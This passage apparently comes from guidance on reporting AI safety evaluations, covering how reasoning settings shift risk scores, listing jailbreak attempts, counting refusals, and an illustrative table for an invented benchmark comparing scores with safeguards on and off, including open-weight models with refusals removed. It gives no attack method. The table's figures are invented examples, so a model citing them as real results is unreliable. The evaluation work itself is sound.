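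The effort column has to include settings that affect safeguards as well as ability. Before Scale AI's extra training, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had a risk score of 25.8 when it reasoned before answering and 56.4 when it didn't. An evaluator who turned reasoning off to save money would have made the model look much less safe. If the safeguards-on test included jailbreaks or repeated attempts, the column should also list how many.

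Evaluators should count refusals on the same tasks they score, so that readers can work out the range of possible scores. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests come from a separate paired test, and evaluators should print them next to this table instead of combining them with the capability scores.

The table below shows results for the invented benchmark. In the last row, a company's classifier raises the number of refused tasks from 5 to 15.

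| Model | Configuration (off / on) | Access (off / on) | Effort | Tasks refused (off / on) | Score, safeguards off | Score, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Helpful-only / all safeguards, no replacement model | Version lent by the developer / public service, with test dates | One attempt per task, same tools and token limit, reasoning on | 0 / 30 | 60% | 42% |
| Open-weight model | Refusals removed / as released | Evaluator's own machines for both | Same | 0 / 5 | 42% | 40% |
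| Open-weight model with a company's classifier | Refusals removed / as released, plus classifier | Evaluator's own machines / company's service | Same | 0 / 15 | 42% | 36% |
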